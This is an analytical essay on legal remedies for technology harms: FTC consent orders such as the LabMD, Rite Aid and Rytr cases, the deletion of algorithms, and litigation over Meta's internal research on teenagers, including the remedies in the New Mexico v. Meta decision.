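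An order binds only the company it names, but lawyers for other companies study it because the statute, Section 5, gives little detail and doesn't mention facial recognition or passwords. A complaint shows what the FTC considers unfair, and the order shows what remedy it will accept. Zweifel-Keegan's *Biased AI systems face the music* compares the result to common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. The comparison gives the orders slightly too much credit, because a judge's precedent follows an argument between two sides, while a consent order contains terms that one company agreed to.

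### LabMD and the word "reasonable"

For years the FTC's data security orders used fairly standard language that required each company to run a comprehensive security program. By 2017 the agency had brought more than sixty data security cases, according to *LabMD FTC Tackling Unfair Data Security Practices Eleventh Circuit* (2017), a brief from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, was one of the few companies that fought the FTC.

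Around 2005, someone installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on the computer of LabMD's billing manager, against company policy. The manager's shared folder later held a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and other details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and the next year Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

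The FTC filed a complaint against LabMD in 2013. An administrative law judge at the agency dismissed it for lack of proof that LabMD's security had harmed consumers or was likely to. The commissioners overruled the judge and ordered LabMD, which had by then closed, to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. Outsiders were to assess the program every two years for twenty years.

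In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a laboratory. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness was an unfair practice, and asked whether a court could enforce the order. He imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD's program lacked some safeguard, "x". The agency's expert would testify that every reasonable program has x, and LabMD's equally qualified expert would testify that many don't. Because the order doesn't mention x, the judge couldn't find a violation by clear and convincing evidence, the standard for contempt. If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, he would be rewriting the order at a hearing meant to enforce it. The FTC could then return for other safeguards, one after another, until the court was managing the company.

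Tjoflat drew on Rule 65(d), which requires injunctions to be specific, and held the FTC's own orders to the same standard because the penalties for violating them are just as severe. He wrote that if the complaint had been only about LimeWire, the FTC could have issued an enforceable order commanding LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs.

His reasoning is open to question, since juries regularly decide whether a surgeon took reasonable care after hearing two experts disagree. But those juries award damages for an injury, while contempt punishes disobedience, and a company should be able to tell from an order what it has to do. The drawback of his approach is that narrow orders become outdated. A rule about unauthorized programs would have prevented this leak but would not have protected data on a stolen laptop.

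The decision is binding only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, though companies that do business in those states can generally take their challenges there.

Smith (2020), in *New and improved FTC data security orders*, describes three changes that the FTC made to its orders in seven settlements in 2019, when he ran its consumer protection bureau. First, the orders now listed specific safeguards aimed at the failures in each complaint. The credit bureau Equifax, for example, had to train employees, control access, install software patches and encrypt data, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Blog Post Highlights Efforts to Strengthen Data Security Orders* (2020). Second, outside assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions and couldn't withhold their working papers from the FTC by claiming certain privileges. Third, senior officers had to certify compliance every year.

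The orders still required a comprehensive program, so the language that failed in LabMD's case remained alongside the specific terms. *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved* (Meal, Visser and colleagues, 2020), whose co-author Meal had represented LabMD, argues that the new orders were not an improvement.

### The Rite Aid order

The FTC's first case over an allegedly biased algorithm was against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain with more than 2,000 stores. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of them to spot suspected shoplifters. Employees put tens of thousands of people on a watchlist, often using poor images from security cameras or phones. When the system matched a shopper to the list, it alerted the staff, usually without a confidence score.

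In December 2023, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system had produced thousands of false matches. According to the complaint, employees followed innocent shoppers, searched them, accused them in front of their families and called the police. The FTC also alleged that the system flagged one person at dozens of stores across the country, and that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black or Asian areas than in mostly white ones. WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Groundbreaking Action Against Rite Aid for Unfair Use of AI* (2024) reports that Rite Aid hadn't asked its vendors whether they had tested the technology, and that both vendors' contracts disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and settled, so no court ruled on them.

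A federal judge entered the Rite Aid settlement on February 26, 2024. A week later, the FTC replaced a 2010 order that the company had allegedly violated (FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*).

The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Most of the other terms would apply only if the company resumed using it after the ban or adopted another biometric security system. Rite Aid would first have to write a risk assessment covering, among other things, how the vendor had developed the algorithm, who lives near the stores and whether shoppers could opt out. It would have to test the system before using it and at least once a year afterward, in conditions close to those in a real store. According to DLA Piper's *Ensuring ethical AI* (2024), the tests must look for statistically significant bias by race, ethnicity, gender, sex, age or disability, separately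 or in combination. If Rite Aid couldn't control the risks it found, it would have to shut the system down.

To comply, a company would have to measure both the share of innocent shoppers the system flags and the share of alerts that are mistaken. These can be very different. Suppose a store has 1,000 visitors a day and the system wrongly flags one innocent visitor in 1,000, or about seven a week. If it also correctly flags one person on the watchlist each week, seven of every eight alerts are wrong. To measure either share, someone has to record how each alert turned out. Rite Aid eventually told employees to report bad matches, but the FTC alleged that the company never made sure they did.

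Error rates by group are even harder to measure, because a drugstore doesn't know its customers' race or disabilities. The FTC's comparison relied on the makeup of the neighborhoods around the stores. A company could instead recruit volunteers who report their own traits and have them walk past its cameras. It would need about 23,500 visits from each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting, with the conventional test of statistical significance, that the system wrongly flags one group at 0.2 percent and the other at 0.1 percent. Each combination of traits, such as older Black women, would need its own sample.

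The order sets no maximum error rate. Its reliance on statistical significance also gives companies a perverse incentive to test on small samples, which will probably show no significant bias however biased the system is. A better order would specify the largest acceptable gap between groups and a minimum sample size.

The notice terms are more precise. Rite Aid would have to tell people when it added them to a watchlist and, with exceptions for safety, when it acted against them because of a match. It would have to give a substantive answer to complaints within 30 days and could keep biometric data for no more than five years. An outsider could check all of this from records. The order also required annual training for the system's operators, but *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lists training among the remedies that may underperform when used alone.

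Outside assessors would examine only Rite Aid's information security program, so no independent party would check the face-matching tests. Alvaro Bedoya, then a commissioner, seems to have noticed this gap. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* reports that he called the order "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like", but warned that future violators should expect an independent assessor.

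Law firms turned the order into checklists for their clients. It is much harder to find out whether the clients then tested anything. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so it will never carry out the tests.

### Deleting a model

Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. The FTC had used this remedy before. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a bankrupt political consulting firm that had harvested Facebook users' data through a personality quiz, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 the photo storage company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models that it had allegedly trained on customers' photos without proper consent. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete algorithms built with data from Kurbo, a diet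 app that had allegedly collected information from children as young as eight without their parents' permission.

The theory is that a business shouldn't keep profiting from a model built on data it had no right to use (EPIC's *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*). Deleting only the data would leave the business free to keep using the model. During training, each example slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and later examples change the same weights again. No part of the finished model corresponds to one customer's photos, so their effect can't be removed by deleting a part.

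The only certain way to remove the data's influence is to train a new model without the data. A facial recognition company can tolerate this, and Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it already had a newer model that used none of the photos. To remove the influence of a tiny fraction of the training text, a large language model's developer might have to repeat a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

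Researchers have developed cheaper methods, called machine unlearning. One method divides the data into portions and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one model, but a company has to plan for this in advance and usually loses some accuracy. Another adjusts the finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen the data. This is difficult to verify, and experimenters have often recovered supposedly forgotten material with a little further training. An order to "remove the influence" of certain chat logs would raise the same problem as the order in LabMD, because experts would disagree about whether the company had complied. An order to delete the model avoids that problem, but a court may find it disproportionate when only a small part of the data was tainted.

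### Facebook's two orders

Facebook agreed to its first FTC order in 2011, and the agency made it final in August 2012. The FTC had accused the company of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. The order prohibited such misrepresentations and required a privacy program, with an outside assessment every two years.

While the FTC's order against Facebook was in force, the Cambridge Analytica quiz collected data on as many as 87 million people, most of whom had never taken it. The outside assessor, the accounting firm PwC, told the FTC in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. This suggests that an assessor whom the company hires to judge whether its program is reasonable can miss a very large failure.

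In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about nine percent of its revenue for the previous year, to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. The new order created a privacy committee of independent directors, partly to limit Mark Zuckerberg's power to make privacy decisions alone, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute draft notes. It also required Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally.

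In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the new order too, and said that the independent assessor had found gaps in its privacy program. Meta disputed the accusations, some of which concerned conduct from before the second order took effect. The first order didn't prevent a major violation, and there is little sign that the second one solved the problem, although its assessor did find gaps. Rite Aid was also a repeat case. These two companies may be unrepresentative, since companies that obey their orders attract less attention.

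### A claimed error rate in Texas

States can make similar settlements under their own consumer protection laws. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarized patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, if it advertises such a figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

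To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate of severe errors is below one in 100,000, as Pieces originally claimed, a tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take a clinician 25,000 hours. The settlement doesn't set an accuracy standard for the product, but it lets a hospital ask how many summaries the company checked and what it counted as severe. A similar term would suit a chatbot company that advertises how rarely its product mishandles a crisis.

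### Rytr and the change of administration

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that had a feature for generating customer reviews. The FTC alleged in September 2024 that the feature helped people deceive consumers, pointing out that some users had produced hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to stop offering any such service, and the order became final on December 16, 2024. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

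A month later Donald Trump became president and made Ferguson chairman. In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democratic commissioners, including Bedoya. In its AI Action Plan, the White House then told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". By December 22, 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador were the only commissioners (Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025)). That day they canceled the Rytr order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first cancellation under the plan.

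Their legal argument is respectable, since the complaint never alleged that anyone had published a fake review written with Rytr and acknowledged that the tool could produce honest first drafts. But the facts and the statute were the same as a year earlier. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* relies on the agency's power to cancel an order whenever the public interest requires it, and says that this takes no stronger showing than issuing the order did. Rytr consented to both the original order and its cancellation, so no judge considered whether the original theory was right.

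A settlement that a court has entered is harder for the FTC to change, because the agency would have to persuade a judge. The plan covers those settlements too. Companies have also begun asking for relief. X Corp., formerly Twitter, petitioned the FTC in 2026 to end its 2022 privacy order, arguing partly that this would advance American leadership in AI (LexBlog).

The FTC still brings AI cases, including several over what companies said about their AI. In August 2026 it finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which will pay $930,000 in total over allegedly false claims about an AI marketing service. It has also acted against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" chatbot, and Workado, which exaggerated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text.

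In September 2025 the FTC used its power to demand information about companion chatbots, giving several companies 45 days to answer questions about their safety and data practices (FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*). Such an order doesn't require any change to a product. The agency had not yet released its report in June 2026, when Ferguson said that it would inform enforcement (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*).

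The agency has also turned against some state AI rules. A policy statement it proposed on July 1, 2026, warns that companies may be deceiving consumers if they steer a model's outputs to comply with AI laws such as Colorado's (Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). Developers could protect themselves by clearly disclosing that they prioritize something other than accuracy. Colorado's law was written to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the FTC had accused Rite Aid of ignoring. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal doesn't identify one false advertisement or deceived consumer, much as Ferguson had complained about the case against Rytr.

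## Social media: what discovery found in company research

Lawsuits over children's use of social media have revealed far more of what was in companies' files than FTC orders, which reveal little. Families, school districts and states have sued Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), TikTok, Snap and Google's YouTube. Their suits have made public a good deal of research that Meta did on its own users and had kept private.

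### Suing over the design

Lawsuits blaming social media companies for harm to users used to fail early. If a family claims that Instagram harmed their daughter by showing her certain posts, Section 230 protects Meta because other users wrote the posts. Lawyers got around this by suing over features that the companies had built themselves. In 2021, a federal appeals court set an important precedent by letting parents sue Snap after a fatal car crash over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Their claim didn't depend on what anyone had posted. According to The Markup (2026), the newer suits mainly argue that the companies designed their products to hook young people and could foresee the consequences.

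Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland, California, held that Section 230 and the First Amendment ruled out only some of these theories. In the states' case against Meta, she limited the unfair design claim to features that alter a person's appearance, features for restricting time on the platform, and the option to have multiple Instagram accounts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). This excluded the endless feed and the recommendation algorithm, which plaintiffs tend to blame most.

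The plaintiffs could still challenge those in other ways. School districts could argue that the companies had failed to warn about addiction, according to Levin Papantonio, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. The states could sue over Meta's own statements, since those didn't come from users, and they collected more than a hundred. In one, from 2021, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Congress that he didn't believe research suggested Meta's products were addictive.

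This theory greatly widened discovery. A plaintiff who sues over a photo filter can ask for files about the filter. To prove that Mosseri's statement was deceptive, the states had to find out what Meta's research actually suggested, so they could ask for almost anything its researchers had written about teenagers.

It isn't settled whether Gonzalez Rogers drew these lines correctly. Meta appealed on Section 230 grounds before trial, but the appeals court dismissed the appeal because, as EPIC explains, a company normally has to wait for a final judgment.

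The federal proceeding covers about 3,000 claims, according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles runs a separate coordinated proceeding for suits in California's state courts. It had about 1,600 plaintiffs at the time of its first trial, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). Twenty-nine states sued Meta together in federal court in 2023, while New Mexico, Tennessee and the District of Columbia sued in their own courts. Meta has therefore had to argue about the same documents before several judges, and a document that one judge keeps sealed can become public in another's court. Gonzalez Rogers also lost patience with sealing requests, and in June 2026 she refused to seal material that the parties had merely called confidential or proprietary.

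### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta and the survey company Nielsen had a group of people stop using Facebook for a week. Afterward the participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta ended the research, known as Project Mercury, without publishing the findings, and internally attributed the findings to the "existing media narrative" about the company. According to Carrier Management (2025), one employee privately insisted that they were valid.

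The story comes from a 235-page brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), in which school districts asked Gonzalez Rogers to let their claims go to trial. The districts' account of why Meta stopped the research is therefore an allegation, supported by quotations that their lawyers chose. According to HackerNoon, Meta replied that the study's method was flawed.

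Meta's explanation is plausible, because people who give up Facebook for a week know they have done it, and those who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better and so report that they do. A week is also short, and press accounts of the brief give neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. But Meta could have tested its explanation, for example by checking whether the improvement was larger among people who had seen the bad press.

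Economists had already published a similar result. They paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US elections and found a small improvement in well-being. Mercury probably added little to the science, but it matters to the plaintiffs as evidence of what Meta knew and how it treated an unwelcome result.

### Problematic use and late nights

Outsiders would have found it much harder to produce Meta's figures on compulsive use. An August 2022 presentation titled "Late Night Use" reported that 18.3 percent of teenagers on Instagram over one week showed behavior associated with problematic use, and that 7.4 percent were using the app at hours when it probably reduced their sleep. Both figures appear in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which ordered Meta to abate a public nuisance.

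Another Meta document defines problematic use, which isn't a diagnosis, as people reporting that they lack control over their use and that it is hurting their lives. The 18.3 percent figure covers teenagers whose behavior fits that pattern, so it will include some who would say they are fine and miss some who aren't. It also doesn't show that Instagram caused the behavior, since a teenager who can't sleep for some other reason may well pick up a phone. Still, 18.3 percent of Instagram's roughly 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024 is nearly 36,000.

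A 2023 presentation quoted in Gonzalez Rogers's order found that 56 percent of the teenage Instagram users surveyed had difficulty managing their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app, which gave Meta a commercial reason to care about the problem.

### Recommending children to adults

In June 2019 Meta tested whether Instagram was helping adults find children. According to an internal report quoted in the New Mexico findings, "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". Users who followed minors' accounts got recommendations for similar accounts and saw photos of teenagers on Instagram's Explore page. The judge also quotes an employee who wrote in an October 2020 chat that a feature called People You May Know was responsible for 80 percent of the adult-minor connections that broke Meta's rules. The judge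 doesn't cite a measurement to support that figure, though the employee may have been repeating one.

An outside researcher could have studied the same problem by creating an account, following children and recording what Instagram recommended next. Journalists and New Mexico's investigators did roughly that in 2023. Such a test can show that the algorithm makes dangerous recommendations to an account that behaves in a certain way, but not how often it makes them to real groomers, because the researcher doesn't know who they are. Meta could identify suspects from users' reports, private messages and its own decisions to remove accounts, then look up which accounts it had recommended to them and the ages listed on those accounts. An analyst at Meta could calculate the 26 percent figure from those records by simple division, but nobody outside the company could even estimate it.

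The finding doesn't include the share of teenagers among the people Instagram recommended to ordinary adults. If that share was also 26 percent, the algorithm wasn't singling out children for groomers, though the recommendations would be just as dangerous. The finding also doesn't include how Meta decided who was a groomer. The tests are old, and Meta has presumably changed the algorithm many times since 2019.

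### What Meta measured and what it published

Other documents cast doubt on figures that Meta did publish. In 2021 Meta asked 13- to 15-year-olds about their experiences during a single week on the platform. Twenty-seven percent had witnessed bullying, 13 percent had received unwanted sexual advances and 8.4 percent had seen content about self-harm, The Next Web reports. Meta's public enforcement reports instead give "prevalence", the share of viewed content that breaks its rules, which is usually tiny.

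Both kinds of figure can be accurate. Suppose bullying makes up 5 of every 10,000 posts and comments that teenagers see, and each teenager sees 2,000 a week. The prevalence is only 0.05 percent, but teenagers see bullying once a week on average, and if it is spread at random, 63 percent of them see some in a given week. Surveys also count experiences that teenagers consider bullying but Meta's rules allow. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who returned as a consultant, emailed Meta's chief product officer about the gap. The New Mexico judge found that the enforcement reports didn't adequately tell the public about the risks to young users.

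Take a Break, a feature that prompts users to stop scrolling, is a simpler example. When Instagram launched it in December 2021, Mosseri wrote that more than 90 percent of the teenagers who turned it on in early tests had kept it on. George Volichenko, who worked on such tools, testified in August 2026 that only two or three of every 1,000 regular teenage users used it, according to MLex (2026), a legal news service. Mosseri put the share at a low single-digit percentage. Volichenko said his team had asked to turn the feature on by default just for 13-year-olds joining Instagram, but couldn't get approval because leaders feared a drop in Instagram's audience figures. Meta made it the default for teenagers in September 2024. An AI company could similarly report how many parents keep its controls on without reporting how few find them.

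### Cherry-picking

Meta generally responds that the plaintiffs have cherry-picked quotations from a very large set of documents. The tobacco companies said the same, but Meta has also cited internal documents in its defense. At the states' trial in August 2026, its lawyer showed jurors a 2023 email in which Instagram's well-being team discussed where Meta should lead the industry in protecting teenagers. Both sides cited the same survey, with the states emphasizing that one in five teenagers felt worse after using the apps and Meta emphasizing that 41 percent felt positive.

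This objection is easy to make against chats. Gonzalez Rogers quotes an employee's message that "IG is a drug", which proves only that one employee thought so. A percentage from a completed study is harder to dismiss unless Meta can produce another study with a different result.

### The lawyers and the slides

Several documents suggest that Meta's lawyers tried to keep findings like these out of researchers' work. Meta gave four of them to the District of Columbia during discovery and then took them back, claiming privilege, so the District had to argue partly from memory. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court read the four documents privately and ruled for the District on October 23, 2025, in the *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*.

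In two of the documents, researchers relay lawyers' advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. Another describes lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The last concerns a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Meta was already facing related lawsuits when its lawyers gave this advice. Williams held that the crime-fraud exception applied, but added in a footnote that she had found only probable cause and had not decided whether Meta committed a crime, fraud or misconduct.

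Meta answered that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Meta asked a higher court to intervene, but the court refused in July 2026 because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that had backed Meta. That standard is hard to meet, so the refusal is only weak evidence that Williams was right.

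Peter Kang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery disputes in the federal cases, read the same four documents and came to the opposite conclusion. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) goes through his reasoning. In one instance, the researchers had discussed changing a study proposal but left the wording alone. In another, they had edited slides on a lawyer's advice, but Meta still had the earlier versions. Kang reasoned that nobody had destroyed evidence if the plaintiffs could compare the drafts, and he ordered Meta to hand them over. The drafts may be more useful than the lawyers' messages for finding out what the lawyers removed, but only if the company's software saves every version.

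Gonzalez Rogers overruled Kang on August 25, 2026, in the middle of the states' trial. The dispute was over a chat among Instagram employees on July 7, 2023, and she held that the lawyers in it had given business advice, not legal advice. Judging by its date and subject, the chat is probably the last of the four D.C. documents.

According to MLex (2026), the employees were preparing slides for Mosseri when a lawyer began editing them, soon joined by at least five more. The lawyers removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and eating-disorder content at 2.5 times. They also changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media to one that they "care deeply". Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, wrote that the edits "could change the outcome of the discussions". A colleague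 guessed that the lawyers didn't want a paper trail leading to executives who might have to testify. The same colleague also copied into the chat a lawyer's instruction to make sure the slides created "no litigation exposure risk" for Mosseri and another executive.

Mosseri testified that he had known none of this and had never encouraged anyone to bring him less information. Fogu said that the 1.5 figure had stayed in the presentation on a different slide, and that the meeting had led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram launched in 2024. If so, the editing did limited damage on that occasion, but Fogu had worried at the time that it would affect the executives' decisions.

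Meta also limited who could read its research. After Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal files in 2021, Instagram moved sensitive work on teenagers to a single team and cut back access across the company, Mosseri testified, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Many companies would restrict access after a leak, but doing so probably also means that fewer of the people building features learn what the research found about those features. Volichenko testified that staff labeled as privileged "essentially anything that we wouldn't want the public to see". He also said his manager had told him not to worry about the safety tools' low adoption, since the team existed partly to protect Meta from upcoming lawsuits. Meta's lawyers deny misusing privilege, and the manager's remark is Volichenko's recollection of a private conversation. Fear of discovery helped stop tobacco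 companies from doing research at all, while at Meta it seems mostly to have affected what researchers wrote down and who could read it.

### A verdict and several settlements

The first verdict in the California proceeding concerned KGM, a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said that social media had addicted her and worsened her depression and suicidal thoughts (Fortune, 2026). In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms. It awarded her $6 million in total (Ortutay, 2026). The case was a bellwether trial, and the verdict is a finding about one person.

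It is harder to tell whether social media harms teenagers in general. Most of the internal figures don't help much because they count behavior or exposure without comparing similar teenagers who do and don't use the apps. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who testified for the states, sees a "clear causal path" from social media to poor well-being. Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that she had never published such a definitive conclusion in an academic paper, and that her conclusion wasn't specific to Facebook or Instagram. One of her charts showed that boys who used no social media were unhappier than boys who used it for up to five hours a day. Meta's experts in New Mexico testified that studies don't definitively establish causation. The judge there thought they had excluded too much of the evidence, and found that Meta's platforms were a substantial contributing cause of the state's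 youth mental health crisis.

TikTok and Snap had settled with KGM before her trial, so their executives didn't have to defend their products to that jury. The first federal trial was due to begin on June 15, according to Atkins's *Social Media Cos. Must Face School In 1st Addiction MDL Trial* (2026). It concerned costs that social media had allegedly imposed on the Breathitt County school district in Kentucky. All four companies settled with the district instead. A May 21 statement from a campaign group, *Tech Oversight Project Statement on Big Tech's MDL Settlement* (2026), names Meta as the last to settle and gives no terms. Because a school district is a public body, a records request might obtain its agreement, but wouldn't work for a settlement with a family.

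The public probably loses more from the cancelled trial than from the terms. The districts' brief has long sections on what TikTok, Snap and YouTube knew about harm to students, and the companies' employees would have had to explain the underlying documents under oath. The next federal trial of a school district's case, Tucson's, is set for January 2027.

The 29 states settled with Meta on August 26, before Mark Zuckerberg had testified (Hendrix, 2026, *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*). Jurors had heard only the day before how much more harmful content teenagers saw than adults. If the two sides had settled two days earlier, those figures might still be private.

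## New Mexico v. Meta: the product rules a judge ordered and refused

New Mexico sued Meta on its own in December 2023 and took the case to judgment. On August 6, 2026, Bryan Biedscheid, a state judge in Santa Fe, issued a 68-page decision that sets rules for how Facebook and Instagram must treat minors in New Mexico. In it, he also explains why he refused much of what the state requested. Detailed product rules usually come from settlements, so the decision is rare evidence of what a judge will impose on a company that hasn't settled.

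### Two trials

The first trial, before a jury in February and March 2026, was about whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms. Biedscheid told the jurors to count the minors in New Mexico who used a platform because they weren't properly informed of its risks, or who wouldn't have used it if they had been. The jurors settled on 37,500 violations on each of two counts, according to techyes, a technology news site. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of the 75,000 violations, Meta owed $375 million. The state had wanted about $2 billion. (In October 2026 another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but Hendricks (2026), in *No corporation is too powerful*, explains that this was a separate case about misleading Facebook users on privacy, misinformation and hate speech.)

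In May, Biedscheid heard three weeks of evidence without a jury on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory. They argued that a court can make a factory stop its emissions and clean up the damage, but can't demolish the factory, interfere with what it makes, or charge it for illnesses it didn't cause. Biedscheid accepted the analogy and used it against Meta and the state equally often. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

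Biedscheid's finding that Meta helped cause the pollution rests partly on the work of Zachary Ward, a health scientist who testified for the state. Using a 2023 survey of New Mexico students, Ward estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they wouldn't have had without social media. He adjusted for the other influences the survey recorded, but a survey taken at one moment can't easily separate cause from effect. The estimate also covers all social media. In a national survey Biedscheid cites, 73 percent of teenagers used YouTube daily and 57 percent used TikTok, compared with 50 percent for Instagram and 20 percent for Facebook. The judge held that Meta was still responsible for its own contribution, and reduced the bill to reflect the other companies' share.

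That bill came to $567 million, payable into a fund that will spend $420 million of it on treatment. The state opened the May trial with a $3.7 billion plan, techyes reported. By June it was asking for $953 million, according to Koch (2026) in *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*. Biedscheid cut the state's proposed fifteen years of spending to five, reasoning that a longer program would treat harms that don't exist yet. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, likens the fund to paying for an environmental cleanup. The comparison matters legally because New Mexico's nuisance statute allows a court to order abatement, but federal judges have read it as not allowing damages.

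### What Meta has to do

The rules last five years and apply to Facebook and Instagram but not WhatsApp, which doesn't recommend strangers or their posts. Meta must limit each user under 18 to 90 hours a month across the two platforms, or about three hours a day. It must not send minors push notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., or between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on school days. It must also hide like counts from minors unless a parent agrees to show them.

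These limits are looser than they may sound. Meta's own data showed that the top one percent of New Mexico teenagers by time on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month. The cap would stop these teenagers, but one who scrolls for two and a half hours every day would never reach it, and one who scrolls for six hours a day would reach it only in the middle of the month. The notification rule lets Meta exempt messages from a user's connections, probably the ones a teenager most wants to answer at night.

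Other rules deal with sexual exploitation. Meta may not recommend a minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to it, or let such an adult message a minor. A human must review, within 48 hours, every report of child sexual exploitation that comes through Meta's reporting tool. This is a good safety specification because the times when a report arrived and was reviewed show whether Meta complied, although they don't show how long the reviewer spent on it.

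The decision also requires a human to look at new abuse material before Meta reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that passes such reports to the police. The commander of the state's internet crimes unit had testified that for about 75 percent of Meta's reports, his officers needed a warrant to open the file because nobody at Meta had viewed it. This requirement follows directly from the evidence, unlike some other rules in the decision.

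Biedscheid took many of the rules from Meta. He called its proposal on notifications "compelling" and wrote that he was "in large measure" adopting its proposals on problematic use. The age-check measures also came from Meta. But Brian Levine, a computer scientist who testified for the state, had recommended the policy of removing adults after a single offense, according to MLex (2026). Biedscheid doesn't say who came up with the 90-hour figure.

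Mike Masnick of Techdirt called Biedscheid Meta's "new product manager", but admitted that Meta had suggested many of the changes and had already made some of them. Ordering a company to keep doing what it already does can still be useful. Meta could have dropped its voluntary protections at any time, but now it needs the state's written agreement or the judge's permission to weaken them, and it risks contempt if it acts without either.

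### What the judge refused

The state wanted Meta to redesign its recommendation algorithms, end infinite scroll and autoplay for minors, verify ages far more strictly and pay for an outside monitor. Meta called many of the terms "hopelessly vague or ambiguous" and others infeasible, and threatened to leave New Mexico, according to MediaPost's *Meta Warns It May Exit New Mexico*.

Biedscheid agreed that the state's requests about the algorithms were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". The state was still adjusting its wording after the trial had ended. Meta complained that this violated due process, and the state answered that it had followed the judge's guidance (MLex, *New Mexico AG defends post-trial submission in social media harm case*, 2026). Either way, engineers could not be questioned at trial about wording that was changed after it ended.

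Biedscheid relied on Section 230 and the First Amendment when he refused to ban infinite scroll and autoplay. Vagueness wasn't the problem, since anyone can see whether a feed ends. He had already held that Section 230 didn't block the nuisance claim itself, but he thought it might still block particular remedies. He was willing to regulate notifications because they often reach people who aren't using the app, and like counts because Meta adds them to posts. He declined to regulate scroll, autoplay and recommendations because they determine how users see other people's posts.

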